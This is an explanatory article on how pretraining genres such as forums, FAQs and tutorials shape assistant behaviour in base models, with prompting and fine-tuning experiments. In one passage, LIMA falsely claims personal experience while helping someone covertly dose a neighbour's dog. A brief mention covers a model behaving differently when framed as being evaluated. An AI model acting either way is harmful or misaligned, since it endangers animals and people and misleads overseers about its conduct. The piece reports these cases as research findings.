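# Which Human Writing Teaches Language Models to Act as Assistants

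## Base models, assistants and the kinds of helpful writing on the web

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models, which developers build in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model by training it to predict what comes next in a very large collection of text, most of it from the web. Post-training, which covers all the later stages, turns the base model into a product that answers requests, declines some of them and keeps a fairly steady manner. Researchers call the character that users meet by default the Assistant.

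Until recently, people wrote nearly all the text used in pretraining, and hardly any of them were writing as AI assistants. Yet a base model with the right prompt will already answer questions helpfully, so it must have learned how from some of that human writing. The obvious candidates are texts written to help strangers, such as question-and-answer forums, FAQs, help pages, tutorials and technical documentation.

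### What a base model does with a question

Mathematically, a base model is a conditional probability distribution, $P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n)$. Given the tokens so far (a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark), it assigns a probability to each possible next token. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the input and repeats. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes the model's task as repeatedly predicting which tokens are likely to come next if the passage came from the public internet. This task doesn't take account of what the person typing wants.

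The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a post-trained version of the base model GPT-3. In one example, the prompt is a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with four more such requests, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that the model was guessing at a pattern, as if the request were text on a random webpage. A request standing alone on a page might well be a worksheet item, which would most likely be followed by another item, so GPT-3's continuation was reasonable by the standard of its training. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the same reason more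 generally, noting that training data may contain lists of questions, so a base model may follow a question with more questions.

Post-trained models still continue the text of a request instead of answering it when the chat formatting is missing. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without that formatting. The model treated the request as a fragment of a Jupyter notebook, a file format for code, and filled in the rest of the file instead of writing a poem.

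For post-training in 2022, OpenAI first hired workers to write sample answers to prompts that customers had submitted. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers, which means training the existing model further on a small, chosen set of texts. The workers also ranked several outputs for the same prompt, and OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to make the language model more likely to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The workers preferred outputs from a 1.3-billion-parameter version of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Because the process used less than 2% of the compute and data used in pretraining, OpenAI suggested that it "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

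Other developers describe base models less favorably. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025), which presents an open multilingual model, says that base models "have not learned basic skills like answering questions". Taken literally, that is too strong. *ListQA* (2026), a test of factual knowledge in list form, had to separate bad answers caused by missing knowledge from those caused by misunderstanding the prompt. A few in-context examples (sample exchanges placed in the prompt) were enough to get base models to produce lists in the right format, and instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests paired with answers) improved the formatting only marginally. But instruction tuning raised the content scores substantially, so its benefit wasn't limited to formatting.

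### Six habits

"Acting like an assistant" involves several habits: answering the question asked, explaining, being courteous, admitting ignorance, declining harmful requests, and stopping when done. In practice, a model can have some of these habits without the others.

Stopping is the easiest habit to isolate. In November 2023 a GitHub user, kennethxian (2023), complained in *A large amount of irrelevant information is generated* that a newly released model, when asked what 1+1 equals, gave the right answer followed by a lot of irrelevant text. A contributor to the project replied that the first releases were just base models. So that model had the habit of answering, at least for sums, without the habit of stopping.

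Answering and declining can conflict. OpenAI warned that training a model to follow instructions may make it easier to misuse, since some instructions are harmful. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training* accordingly treats refusals as a separate kind of training example, pairing dangerous questions with answers that decline them. Admitting ignorance is a third behavior, distinct from both. Shanahan and colleagues imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup and which names France as the reigning champions. A helpful, knowledgeable person would either know the result or admit not knowing it, but the model does neither because it is playing such a person as of 2018.

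The bundle is split because its habits may have come from different kinds of writing. The rest of this paragraph is inferred from the form of each genre, and nobody quoted so far has measured it. A tutorial explains at length, often without a question to answer. A forum reply addresses one person's particular problem, in whatever tone the writer happens to use. An FAQ gives a short answer to each question and then moves on to the next, so a model that learned from FAQs would learn to answer and then continue with a question nobody had asked. This is a common complaint about base models, and a user in the Hugging Face thread *How to stop Llama from generating follow-up questions and excessive conversation* fixed it by switching to the post-trained version. It is harder to think of a common web genre in which people ask for dangerous things and get a polite refusal, so if one habit had to come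 mostly from post-training, declining would be a good guess.

### How much of the web is helpful writing

The best available count of how common these genres are comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025). *Organize the Web* presents WebOrganizer, a tool that sorts web pages by topic and, separately, into 24 formats. "Format" covers a page's style, purpose and venue, which is close to what "genre" means here.

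The team started with 1.6 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and cut this to 200 billion by removing junk and duplicates. A smaller Llama model first labelled a million pages with less compute. Llama-3.1-405B, a large post-trained model from Meta, then assigned one format to each of 100,000 pages based on their text and web addresses. The team trained a classifier on these labels, with 140 million parameters, small enough to run over the whole sample.

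The table lists the six formats closest to what an assistant does. Its last two columns show how the shares change when developers keep only the pages that score best on a quality filter. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext scores them for resemblance to a reference collection made up mostly of conversations with GPT-4.

| Format | What it covers | Share of sample | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
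|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment section | Discussion forums and comments with multiple posts, including Reddit | 8.3% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| Tutorial | How-to guides, recipes, online lessons | 3.6% | 6.7% | 5.1% |
| Q&A forum | User forums with an explicit question-and-answer format, such as Quora and Stack Exchange | 0.8% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Customer support | An organisation's help content for a general audience, such as a troubleshooting guide | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.3% |
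| Documentation | Technical writing for developers and experts, including source code | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| FAQ | Pages in the frequently-asked-questions format | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The five formats other than comment sections make up 6.2% of the sample. Comment sections are left out because people argue and joke in them at least as much as they help. By comparison, personal blogs make up 22.9% and product pages 11.5%. FAQs are only 0.4%, but 0.4% of 200 billion tokens is 800 million tokens, and developers now pretrain on trillions, so models still train on plenty of FAQs.

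The small percentages are uncertain. On held-out pages, the classifier matched the large Llama's choice of format 91.8% of the time, and 80.5% for the worst format. But Wettig and colleagues counted only pages where the large model was at least 75% confident, which excluded about a fifth of them. Errors of that size matter most for rare formats. If the classifier mislabelled 1% of the blog text as FAQ, that would account for more than half of the FAQ share. The categories also hide some helpful writing. Each page gets a single label, so a blog post answering a reader's letter counts as a blog. The team merged discussion forums with comment sections because the labelling models could not reliably tell them apart, so a Reddit thread in which one user asks a question and another explains the answer counts toward that merged category's 8.3% rather than toward Q&A forums.

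"Customer support" is the label most likely to mislead, because it refers to help pages, not conversations between agents and customers. Real support chats sit in company databases, and tutoring sessions mostly happen in person or behind a login, where a crawler that collects public pages can't reach them. None of the 24 formats is for either kind of conversation. Some transcripts do leak onto the open web, and a developer could buy or license private logs, but an ordinary crawl mostly lacks examples of the two jobs that a chat assistant most resembles. A base model probably learned whatever it knows about the manner of support agents and private tutors from help pages, lessons, and other people's descriptions and complaints.

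The DCLM-fasttext filter is in effect a crude search for web text that sounds like an assistant. Its column shows that it tripled the share of Q&A forums, more than doubled FAQs and documentation, and cut help pages by about half. This is weak evidence that forum answers are closer to assistant prose than corporate help pages are. The filter uses only single words and pairs of adjacent words, and it nearly tripled creative writing as well. Its reference collection also drew on Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, which by itself would favour forum pages.

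Wettig and colleagues measured one effect of format directly. They trained 512 very small models on different data mixtures and used the results to predict which mixture would do best on each of two benchmarks. For MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, the predicted best mixture had three times the usual share of Q&A forums and about six times the usual share of academic writing. For HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it had almost six times the usual share of tutorials. A billion-parameter model trained on a format mixture chosen for both tests averaged 53.4% across nine benchmarks, against 51.6% for one trained on the ordinary mixture. Format therefore measurably affects what a model gets right, but these benchmarks don't test courtesy, candour or refusal.

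### Choosing a character, or building one

The persona selection model is the most developed explanation of why a few percent of the pretraining text would still shape the finished assistant after so much deliberate training. Marks and colleagues, writing for the AI company Anthropic, set it out in February 2026. They claim that a language model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. They also claim that post-training elicits and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, whose traits largely explain how the product behaves.

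*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the set of characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. A model that can work out who is speaking can better predict what they will write next, so training a model to predict text rewards it for identifying the speaker.

For the second claim, Marks and colleagues suggest asking of each training example what sort of character would give this response to that input. Training makes the Assistant more like that sort of character. One experiment they cite trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and the model began to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late 1870s. Someone who uses those names is probably living in the nineteenth century. In the strictest version of the idea, fine-tuning on a response $y$ to an input $x$ works roughly like Bayes' rule:

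$$P(\text{persona} \mid x, y) \propto P(y \mid x, \text{persona}) \, P(\text{persona})$$

Genre would affect the last term, which represents how plausible each character was under the model before post-training. That depends on which characters appeared in the pretraining text and how clearly they stood out.

Marks and colleagues do not claim to have originated the general idea. The pseudonymous writer janus published the essay "Simulators" in September 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. As the blog Astral Codex Ten summarised it, janus argued that GPT models fit none of the designs that earlier theorists had debated, such as the "genie" that follows orders or the "oracle" that answers questions. Janus held that they were simulators, and that they simulated the characters in their output. Shanahan and colleagues similarly proposed that a chat system role-plays, drawing on a repertoire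 of characters from novels, screenplays, biographies, interviews and news. They added that models play the helpful assistant well because the training set has "plenty of examples of such behaviour". That is the claim at issue here, and they gave no count of the examples and did not say what kind of text they were in.

Alternatively, post-training may build much of the Assistant from scratch. Reinforcement learning can create new abilities this way, and has produced superhuman chess and Go programs that started from random play and used no human games. If the Assistant were built like that, the genres in the pretraining data would explain its vocabulary but little of its character.

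The evidence so far mostly favours the view that post-training reuses features learned in pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) extracted directions corresponding to character traits from a model's internal activations early in pretraining, and found that adding them to the post-trained model still shifted the same traits. This shows that the directions still work after post-training, but not whose writing produced them. Marks and colleagues also report exceptions. A small share of internal features, under 1% in one study, exist only in post-trained models, and these often concern refusal, responses to false information, or questions about the model's emotions. They also concede that features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret, which would lead researchers to overestimate how common they are.

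The post-trained model is not a pure predictor either. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a dice problem and a request to help poison a city's water supply. It wrote the dice problem 88% of the time and the poisoning request 1%, while its base model typically stayed near even odds across variants of the test. OpenAI's figure of less than 2% also dates from 2022, and post-training has grown a great deal since. It seems most likely that explanation and ordinary courtesy come mostly from the base model and refusal mostly from post-training, but this is a guess from indirect evidence. More direct tests now exist, such as the fine-tuning on stories about human characters in *Story Imprinting* (2026). Newer base models complicate the question because they may have picked up assistant manners from other models' output, a possibility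 that *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) could not rule out for Llama or Mistral.

If the Assistant is largely inherited from human writing, its values are too. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* describes the Assistant as pieced together from fragments of many speakers, with those speakers' values, including some its developers never intended. The author of a help page works for the company that makes the product. A forum volunteer doesn't, and may care more about being right than being kind. A teacher may deliberately hold back the answer. Which habits did language models learn from each kind of writer, and which values did they pick up with those habits?

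## Prompting base models to answer like assistants

The easiest way to find out what a base model learned in pretraining is to change its prompt without training it further. If adding a few hundred well-chosen words before a question gets the model to answer politely and at length, it didn't need post-training to learn how. Researchers have run versions of this experiment since 2021. The earliest models they tested are obsolete but useful here because their training data contained very little chatbot-written text.

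### Fourteen written dialogues

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) first tried to make a helpful, honest and harmless assistant by prompting alone. They put 14 invented conversations between a human and an AI assistant, about 4,600 words in total, before each user's message and had a base model continue the text. Team members Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote the conversations offhand, before the team had any tests to optimise for.

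The GitHub user jareddk posted the full text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. It opens by describing the assistant as polite, honest, emotionally aware and "humble-but-knowledgeable", and the conversations fit that description. When someone asks whether salt matters in making spaghetti, the assistant first checks that they mean the cooking water. It then says it isn't sure they would taste the difference under the sauce, and suggests a taste test. When someone asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends Google or Wikipedia because its "memory is a bit hazy", and gives a tentative answer only when pressed. It also teaches a beginner a first line of Python and, in one long exchange, helps a person sort out their feelings about a friend's parenting, mostly by asking questions and restating the replies.

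Almost all of this is closer to private tutoring and counselling than to a help page or an FAQ, and web crawls mostly miss such conversations. The models could still hold them, but with 14 examples to copy, they didn't need to have seen many before.

Askell and colleagues tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. One test used about 200 pairs of replies that the researchers had written, with roughly 50 pairs each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and everything else. They scored each reply $a$ to a question $q$ by

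$$\log \frac{P(a \mid q)}{P(a)},$$

which measures how much more probable the question makes the reply, and counted how often the better reply scored higher. The prompt improved the results, and accuracy rose faster with model size when the prompt was there. Toxicity showed a similar pattern. Without the prompt, larger models produced more toxic text. With it, they produced less, and after toxic openings the reduction was greatest in the largest models. On Python exercises the prompt hurt small models and helped those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Askell and colleagues' explanation is that larger models are better at recognising the framing implied by a prompt.

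The results for individual habits are less even. Models often avoided harmful behaviour, although no dialogue in the prompt shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request. One dialogue does show it declining to say whether women should be housewives, which gave the models some example of refusing. The models did best on honesty in the written test, but that score overstates their honesty, because they made things up when people talked to them.

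The models relied partly on software to stop in the right place. A model marked the end of its reply by writing the label that introduces the human's next message, and the program cut the text there. The researchers left unprompted models out of their comparisons with human raters because those models would rarely have kept to the dialogue format or stopped correctly. When the researchers let the text run on in the toxicity test, the model also wrote the human's next message, typically thanking the assistant and praising its work. So the base model was continuing the whole conversation, not just the assistant's side.

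### From nine retrieved examples to three fixed ones

Two years later Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, tried the same thing on Meta's Llama 2, choosing new examples for each request. A search program picked the most similar of 9,716 stored requests, about nine on average, and put them in the prompt with answers written by GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then compared the base model's answers with those of text-davinci-003, an older post-trained OpenAI model. The 13-billion-parameter base model won 11.4% of comparisons without examples and 78.4% with them. A model of the same size fine-tuned on about 9,000 examples won 76.9%, and Meta's own chat version won 84.1%.

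Han also tried examples picked at random, and the base model still won 62.9% of the time. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came from having some questions with good answers in the prompt, whether or not they were related to the request. As in 2021, the program ended the reply when the model began to write another question.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a method that shortens the prompt to a brief description of the assistant and three fixed examples, 671 words in total. The paper also lists what base models do wrong without examples: they repeat the question, invent further questions, add background to the question, or answer it in a way people don't like, for instance incoherently. In the first three cases, the model continues the text instead of answering, as GPT-3 did with the moon-landing request.

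Each answer in URIAL's examples greets the user, and the two that don't refuse a request then give a numbered list. Lin and colleagues modelled this style on ChatGPT, whose answers they found better structured, more engaging and more polite than plain ones. The table shows how much the style mattered for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, whose answers GPT-4 scored from 1 to 5.

| Model and prompt | Helpfulness | Clarity | Engagement | Average length in words |
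|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, no examples | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.09 | 162 |
| Base, plain examples | 3.32 | 4.33 | 3.23 | 87 |
| Base, retrieved examples | 3.98 | 4.52 | 4.02 | 157 |
| Base, URIAL | 4.22 | 4.81 | 4.65 | 200 |
| Post-trained chat version | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.70 | 247 |

Plain examples made the base model's answers clearer and about half as long, but hardly more engaging. The URIAL examples brought it close to the chat version on every measure in the table. These results are good evidence that answering and being courteous are separate habits, since a prompt can produce the first without much of the second. They are weaker evidence about quality, because GPT-4, which judged the answers, is itself a chat assistant and may rate answers that sound like its own more highly. However, Lin and colleagues found that its judgments agreed with human ones 87.8% of the time.

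Their other experiment compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 token by token. The chat version answered 1,000 requests, always choosing its most probable next token. At each position, the researchers gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the token the chat version had chosen. It ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and among its top three at 92.2%. The models disagreed mostly on tokens that conveyed manner or caution, such as "Thank", "Hello", "However", "Remember", "sorry" and "cannot", while the words that carried the facts of an answer mostly matched. Lin and colleagues took this as support for the view that post-training is largely superficial.

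The percentages overstate how similar the two models are. At every position after the first, the base model was continuing an answer that the chat version had already begun. Lin and colleagues mention that a base model will answer fluently when given the words "Thank you for asking! The". Those words make it obvious that the text is an answer, which is the hardest part of the task. Lin and colleagues also found that the two models differ most in the first few tokens, as one would expect if the opening determines what kind of text follows. The percentages count "cannot" and "the" equally, though a single "cannot" can turn an explanation into a refusal.

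### How much post-training still adds

Lin and colleagues reported that URIAL beat the official post-trained versions of two strong base models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, repeated the comparison on MT-Bench, which scores answers to a request and a follow-up request from 1 to 10. The post-trained version had the higher average score over the two answers in all nine pairs. Some margins were very small. For the largest Llama 2, the post-trained version scored 7.20 and the base model with URIAL scored 7.11. The base version of GPT-4, which OpenAI let them use, scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the finished model scored 8.99.

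Much of the gap came from the follow-ups. GPT-4's base version scored 7.96 on first requests and 5.04 on follow-ups. Each URIAL example contains one question and one answer, like an entry in an FAQ, which has no follow-up questions. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two exchanges each, Llama-3.1-8B's follow-up score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

They also found that part of URIAL's success came from how the program picks each word. Lin and colleagues always took the most probable token and penalised repetition. With the same settings and no examples, the base model Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on first requests, against 7.00 with URIAL. A repetition penalty makes it harder for the model to copy out the question, which is the first failure on Lin and colleagues' list. Some "base model behaviour" is therefore a product of the sampling settings.

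By 2025 the debate had moved from whether a prompted base model scores as well as a post-trained one to whether post-training produces answers that the base model couldn't. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that it mostly doesn't. In one of their examples, the question is what medicine to take for a cold. Five samples from a base model include a sensible paragraph on painkillers, advice to take a hot bath and rest, a warning about antibiotics, and a block of computer data listing doses. The post-trained model gives one long answer that combines most of the useful material and leaves out the data block.

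They then tried to prompt the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and Mistral base models to reproduce the answers of their post-trained versions. For each question, they sampled five answers from the base model, kept the one that shared the most vocabulary with the post-trained answer, and compared that overlap with the overlap between two post-trained answers. With the best prompts, the Llama 2 base model came close. Its overlap was 0.33, compared with 0.34 between post-trained answers, on 50 open-ended questions, many of them from forums, and 0.31 compared with 0.36 on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions.

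But those prompts contained a summary of the answer the base model was meant to reproduce. This shows that a base model can write in the assistant's manner when given the content, but not that it would produce that content without help. Lake and colleagues consider it reasonable to say that a model has a capacity if a prompt can consistently bring it out. That seems right for tone and layout, but it's a generous standard for content, because a prompt with enough hints supplies part of the answer.

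In mathematics, however, post-training can evidently add skill. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied reinforcement learning directly to base models, using 8,000 training samples. The trained models eventually solved more problems in one attempt than the base models had solved in eight, so training did more than pick out the best of a handful of answers. The prompting results suggest that post-training has less to add when the goal is to make a model answer like an assistant.

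### The prompt as a clue to the kind of page

It is tempting to think that these prompts work by giving the base model instructions. Zhao and colleagues tested this by removing URIAL's written rules, which ask for helpful, respectful and honest answers, and found no clear effect. Adding examples, by contrast, steadily raised the score on first requests. A better explanation is that the examples are evidence about what kind of page the text comes from, and the model continues it as such a page would continue. If $g$ stands for a genre, then

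$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_{g} P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, g)\, P(g \mid \text{prompt}).$$

The first factor is the chance that a page of genre $g$ follows the question with a direct answer, and the second is the weight the prompt gives to that genre. The formula is an inference about how base models behave, and it is simplified because it assumes the prompt affects the chance of a direct answer only through the genre weights.

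Some invented numbers show how it works:

| Genre | Chance of a direct answer | Weight given a bare question | Weight given a question-and-answer layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam sheet | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Forum | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| FAQ | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Other | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 |

For the bare question, the chance of a direct answer is

$$0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.305.$$

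With the question-and-answer layout it is

$$0.1 \times 0.05 + 0.3 \times 0.6 + 0.55 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.685.$$

The chance more than doubles, although what the model has learned about each genre hasn't changed. By Bayes' rule, this shift in the weights means the layout is 27.5 times as likely to appear on an FAQ page as on an exam sheet. This ratio is plausible, since exam sheets seldom include the answers.

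Zhao and colleagues ran an experiment that fits this account well, though they designed it for another purpose. They took URIAL's three examples apart and tested the pieces on two base models:

| What the prompt contained | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
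| Questions with answers to questions of a different type | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Three sample questions without answers made both models worse. They should have done no harm if the prompt simply told the model what people ask and what they want, but the result would make sense if a string of unanswered questions looks like an exam sheet. The answers alone worked almost as well as the complete examples, presumably because a page of helpful explanations is recognisable without the questions. Answers in the wrong style lowered scores the most. Wrong answers in the right style left scores close to those with no examples, so content also mattered.

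The formula also predicts that even if the prompt leads the model to assign a probability of 1 to continuing an FAQ, the chance of a direct answer in the example can't go above 0.9. Zhao and colleagues found that scores stopped improving after 10 to 30 examples in the prompt. Fine-tuning on up to 4,000 examples kept helping, which makes sense if fine-tuning changes the model's predictions about pages in general, including how an FAQ would answer.

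Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference between prompting and fine-tuning with counting. If the prompt contains the numbers from 1 to 63, a model assigns nearly all the probability to 64 coming next. If they instead fine-tune the model on that sequence, it assigns very high probability to the correct next number when counting, but doesn't predict that a new text will start at 64. Fine-tuning changes what sort of text the model predicts, whereas a prompt gives it a position in a particular text.

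None of these experiments ran the most direct test, which would put one question into several frames (a forum thread, an FAQ, a support chat, a tutoring transcript) and compare the answers for length, courtesy and admissions of ignorance. The nearest is a pilot in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), which presented the same items to the base model OLMo-3-7B as a safety evaluation, as real use, or with neither description. The model refused about 11 percentage points more often when the prompt described real use than in either other condition. So changing the frame can alter how a recent base model responds to the same item. But the frames differed in stated purpose, not genre, and the comparison used only about 20 items.

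### Newer base models

Most of these results come from models released in 2024 or earlier, but some newer base models still treat an instruction as text to complete. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a small base model from the Ministral 3 family doing this. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026), which compares 120 base models with their post-trained versions, found that base models' output depends heavily on how a prompt ends. The models put about 90% of their probability on the possible decisions when the prompt ended in unfinished structured data with a gap for the decision, but less than 10% when the ending was looser.

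Other recent base models answer questions with little or no prompting to act as assistants. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 500 mathematics questions to six base models. They presented each question alone, inside a description of a conversation between a user and an assistant, and in the chat format used for Alibaba's Qwen models. GPT-4o-mini classified each output as an attempt to answer or a continuation of the text. Given only the question, the Qwen2.5 models answered every time, while DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often. The description of a conversation made DeepSeek-V3-Base and Llama answer more often.

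Frames made the Qwen models worse. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2% with the bare question and 23.8% with four worked examples in the prompt. The description of a conversation, which had helped DeepSeek and Llama, reduced its score to 0.0%. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's pretraining included questions joined directly to their answers. They note that the developers of Qwen2.5-Math used question-and-answer data from a chat model at that stage. In the formula's terms, such training would make "page with an answer" the most likely genre for any bare mathematics question.

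That makes newer base models poor evidence of what human writing teaches, and *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* treats the older OpenAI model davinci-002 as a cleaner example. Liu and colleagues also tested only mathematics, where answering is easy to recognise and courtesy hardly comes up.

### Why prompting can't identify the source

Even with a perfectly clean base model, a successful prompt would show that a behaviour is available, but not which documents taught it. Suppose the invented numbers for forums and FAQs were swapped, so that forums answer directly 90% of the time and have a weight of 0.55, while FAQs answer directly 60% of the time and have a weight of 0.3. The total rate of direct answers would still be 0.685, so someone watching the outputs could not tell that most of those answers now came from forums.

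The style of the examples is also a problem, because Han's sample answers came from GPT-3.5 and Lin and colleagues styled theirs on ChatGPT. A base model that greets the user and writes a numbered list after reading such examples may only be imitating them, so its answers don't show that training on web text would have made it write that way without them. When Lin and colleagues used plain examples, the model mostly gave plain answers.

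The 2021 experiment is therefore the best evidence here that human writing was enough, because people wrote its examples and its models predated ChatGPT. The models' training text was 55% filtered web pages and 32% books. The rest included Stack Exchange, Wikipedia, film scripts and public chat logs about the operating system Ubuntu, which are probably much closer to live technical support than a company help page. Any of these sources could have taught a model how one person patiently helps another, and Askell and colleagues had no reason to train a second model without one of them to find out which did.

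## Fine-tuning base models on forum answers, how-to articles and other sources

Training one large model with forum pages in its pretraining data and another without them would be expensive. Fine-tuning is much cheaper, so researchers have fine-tuned base models on text from chosen sources and compared the results. These experiments control the genre, but they test how well it brings out assistant-like behaviour in a model already trained on all the others, which is slightly different from testing what a model learns from that genre during pretraining.

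### A thousand examples

For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA base model on exactly 1,000 prompts with answers, without reinforcement learning. The table shows where the examples came from. The last column is calculated from the average answer lengths.

| Source | Examples | Average answer length in tokens | Share of all answer text |
|---|---|---|---|
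| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 | 15% |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 | 15% |
| wikiHow articles | 200 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit, r/WritingPrompts | 150 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks | 50 | 92 | 1% |
| Written by the researchers | 200 | 334 | 10% |

Counted by examples, forum answers are the largest group. Counted by length, about half of what the model learned to write was how-to articles.

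The Reddit examples are stories rather than help. They come from r/WritingPrompts, where one user posts a premise and others write stories based on it. Zhou and colleagues found that Reddit users tend to upvote witty or sarcastic comments over informative ones, so they picked these examples by hand. They took some test questions from r/AskReddit but didn't train on any of its answers, because the top ones weren't reliable.

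The researchers trusted Stack Exchange more and used a program to select its answers. The program took high-scoring questions from many of the site's communities and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. It discarded answers that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers, and it removed links and images from the rest. For wikiHow, the title became the question and the article became the answer, with "This article" changed to "The following answer". The researchers also wrote their own answers in a uniform tone, often acknowledging the question before answering it. Thirteen of these answers refuse all or part of a harmful request.

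The Stack Exchange rules remove much of the typical forum style, so the remaining answers read more like short reference articles. The first-person rule excludes a reply that begins "I had this problem last year", and the length rule excludes a one-line fix.

Crowd workers compared the resulting model, also called LIMA, with the leading products of the time on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 65%. Those products are long obsolete, but the comparison shows that a base model needed little fine-tuning to become a passable assistant.

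The habits didn't all transfer equally well. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. In one prompt, the writer planned to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet. LIMA began its answer with "I have used Benadryl (diphenhydramine) to quiet dogs before" and gave advice on dosing. It was claiming an experience that a language model can't have had, but that many people on pet forums have. The filter had removed first-person answers from the Stack Exchange data, so this voice probably came from pretraining, although the stories and the researchers' own answers could have contributed.

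LIMA was also weak at conversation at first, because every training example had one question and one answer. It failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten live conversations. After Zhou and colleagues added 30 dialogues, 20 of them edited from Stack Exchange comment chains, a newly trained version failed on 1 of 46 turns. Zhao and colleagues' longer prompt examples later had a similar effect.

### Forum answers against how-to articles

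To compare sources, Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 2,000 examples from one source at a time. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of five answers to each test prompt on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Fine-tuning data | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | 3.83 |
| wikiHow | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | 3.33 |

Zhou and colleagues attribute the gap between filtered Stack Exchange and wikiHow to Stack Exchange's more varied questions, since every wikiHow prompt asks how to do something. They acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Length could matter, because the wikiHow articles are more than three times as long as the selected forum answers, and a model trained only on them might turn every reply into a long article. The test prompts could also favor Stack Exchange, since 70 of the 300 came from another forum, r/AskReddit.

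The unfiltered Stack Exchange score is better evidence about genre than the filtered one. Filtering raised the grade by 0.50 points, more than the 0.34 points between filtered Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and without it the forum answers came last. So forum writing is especially good training for an assistant only when it already resembles an assistant's answers. The filter selected for both votes and style, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Training on 16 times as many filtered examples left the grade about the same.

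These results all come from a single grade for helpfulness, so they don't show whether answers from the model fine-tuned on forum posts were blunter than those from the model fine-tuned on wikiHow, or whether they acknowledged gaps in knowledge more often.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues used these results to argue for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment (here, post-training) teaches it which "subdistribution of formats" to use when it talks to users. If this is right, a small set of examples should be enough for post-training, and most of an assistant's abilities come from the pretraining text.

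Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call this an over-simplification at best. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral base models on growing sets of examples in mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and instruction following. Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

$$P \propto D^{1/b},$$

where $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. A curve like this keeps rising, though more and more slowly. When they sorted the wrong answers by type, mistakes of format had mostly levelled off after 100 examples, while mistakes of reasoning kept falling as they added more.

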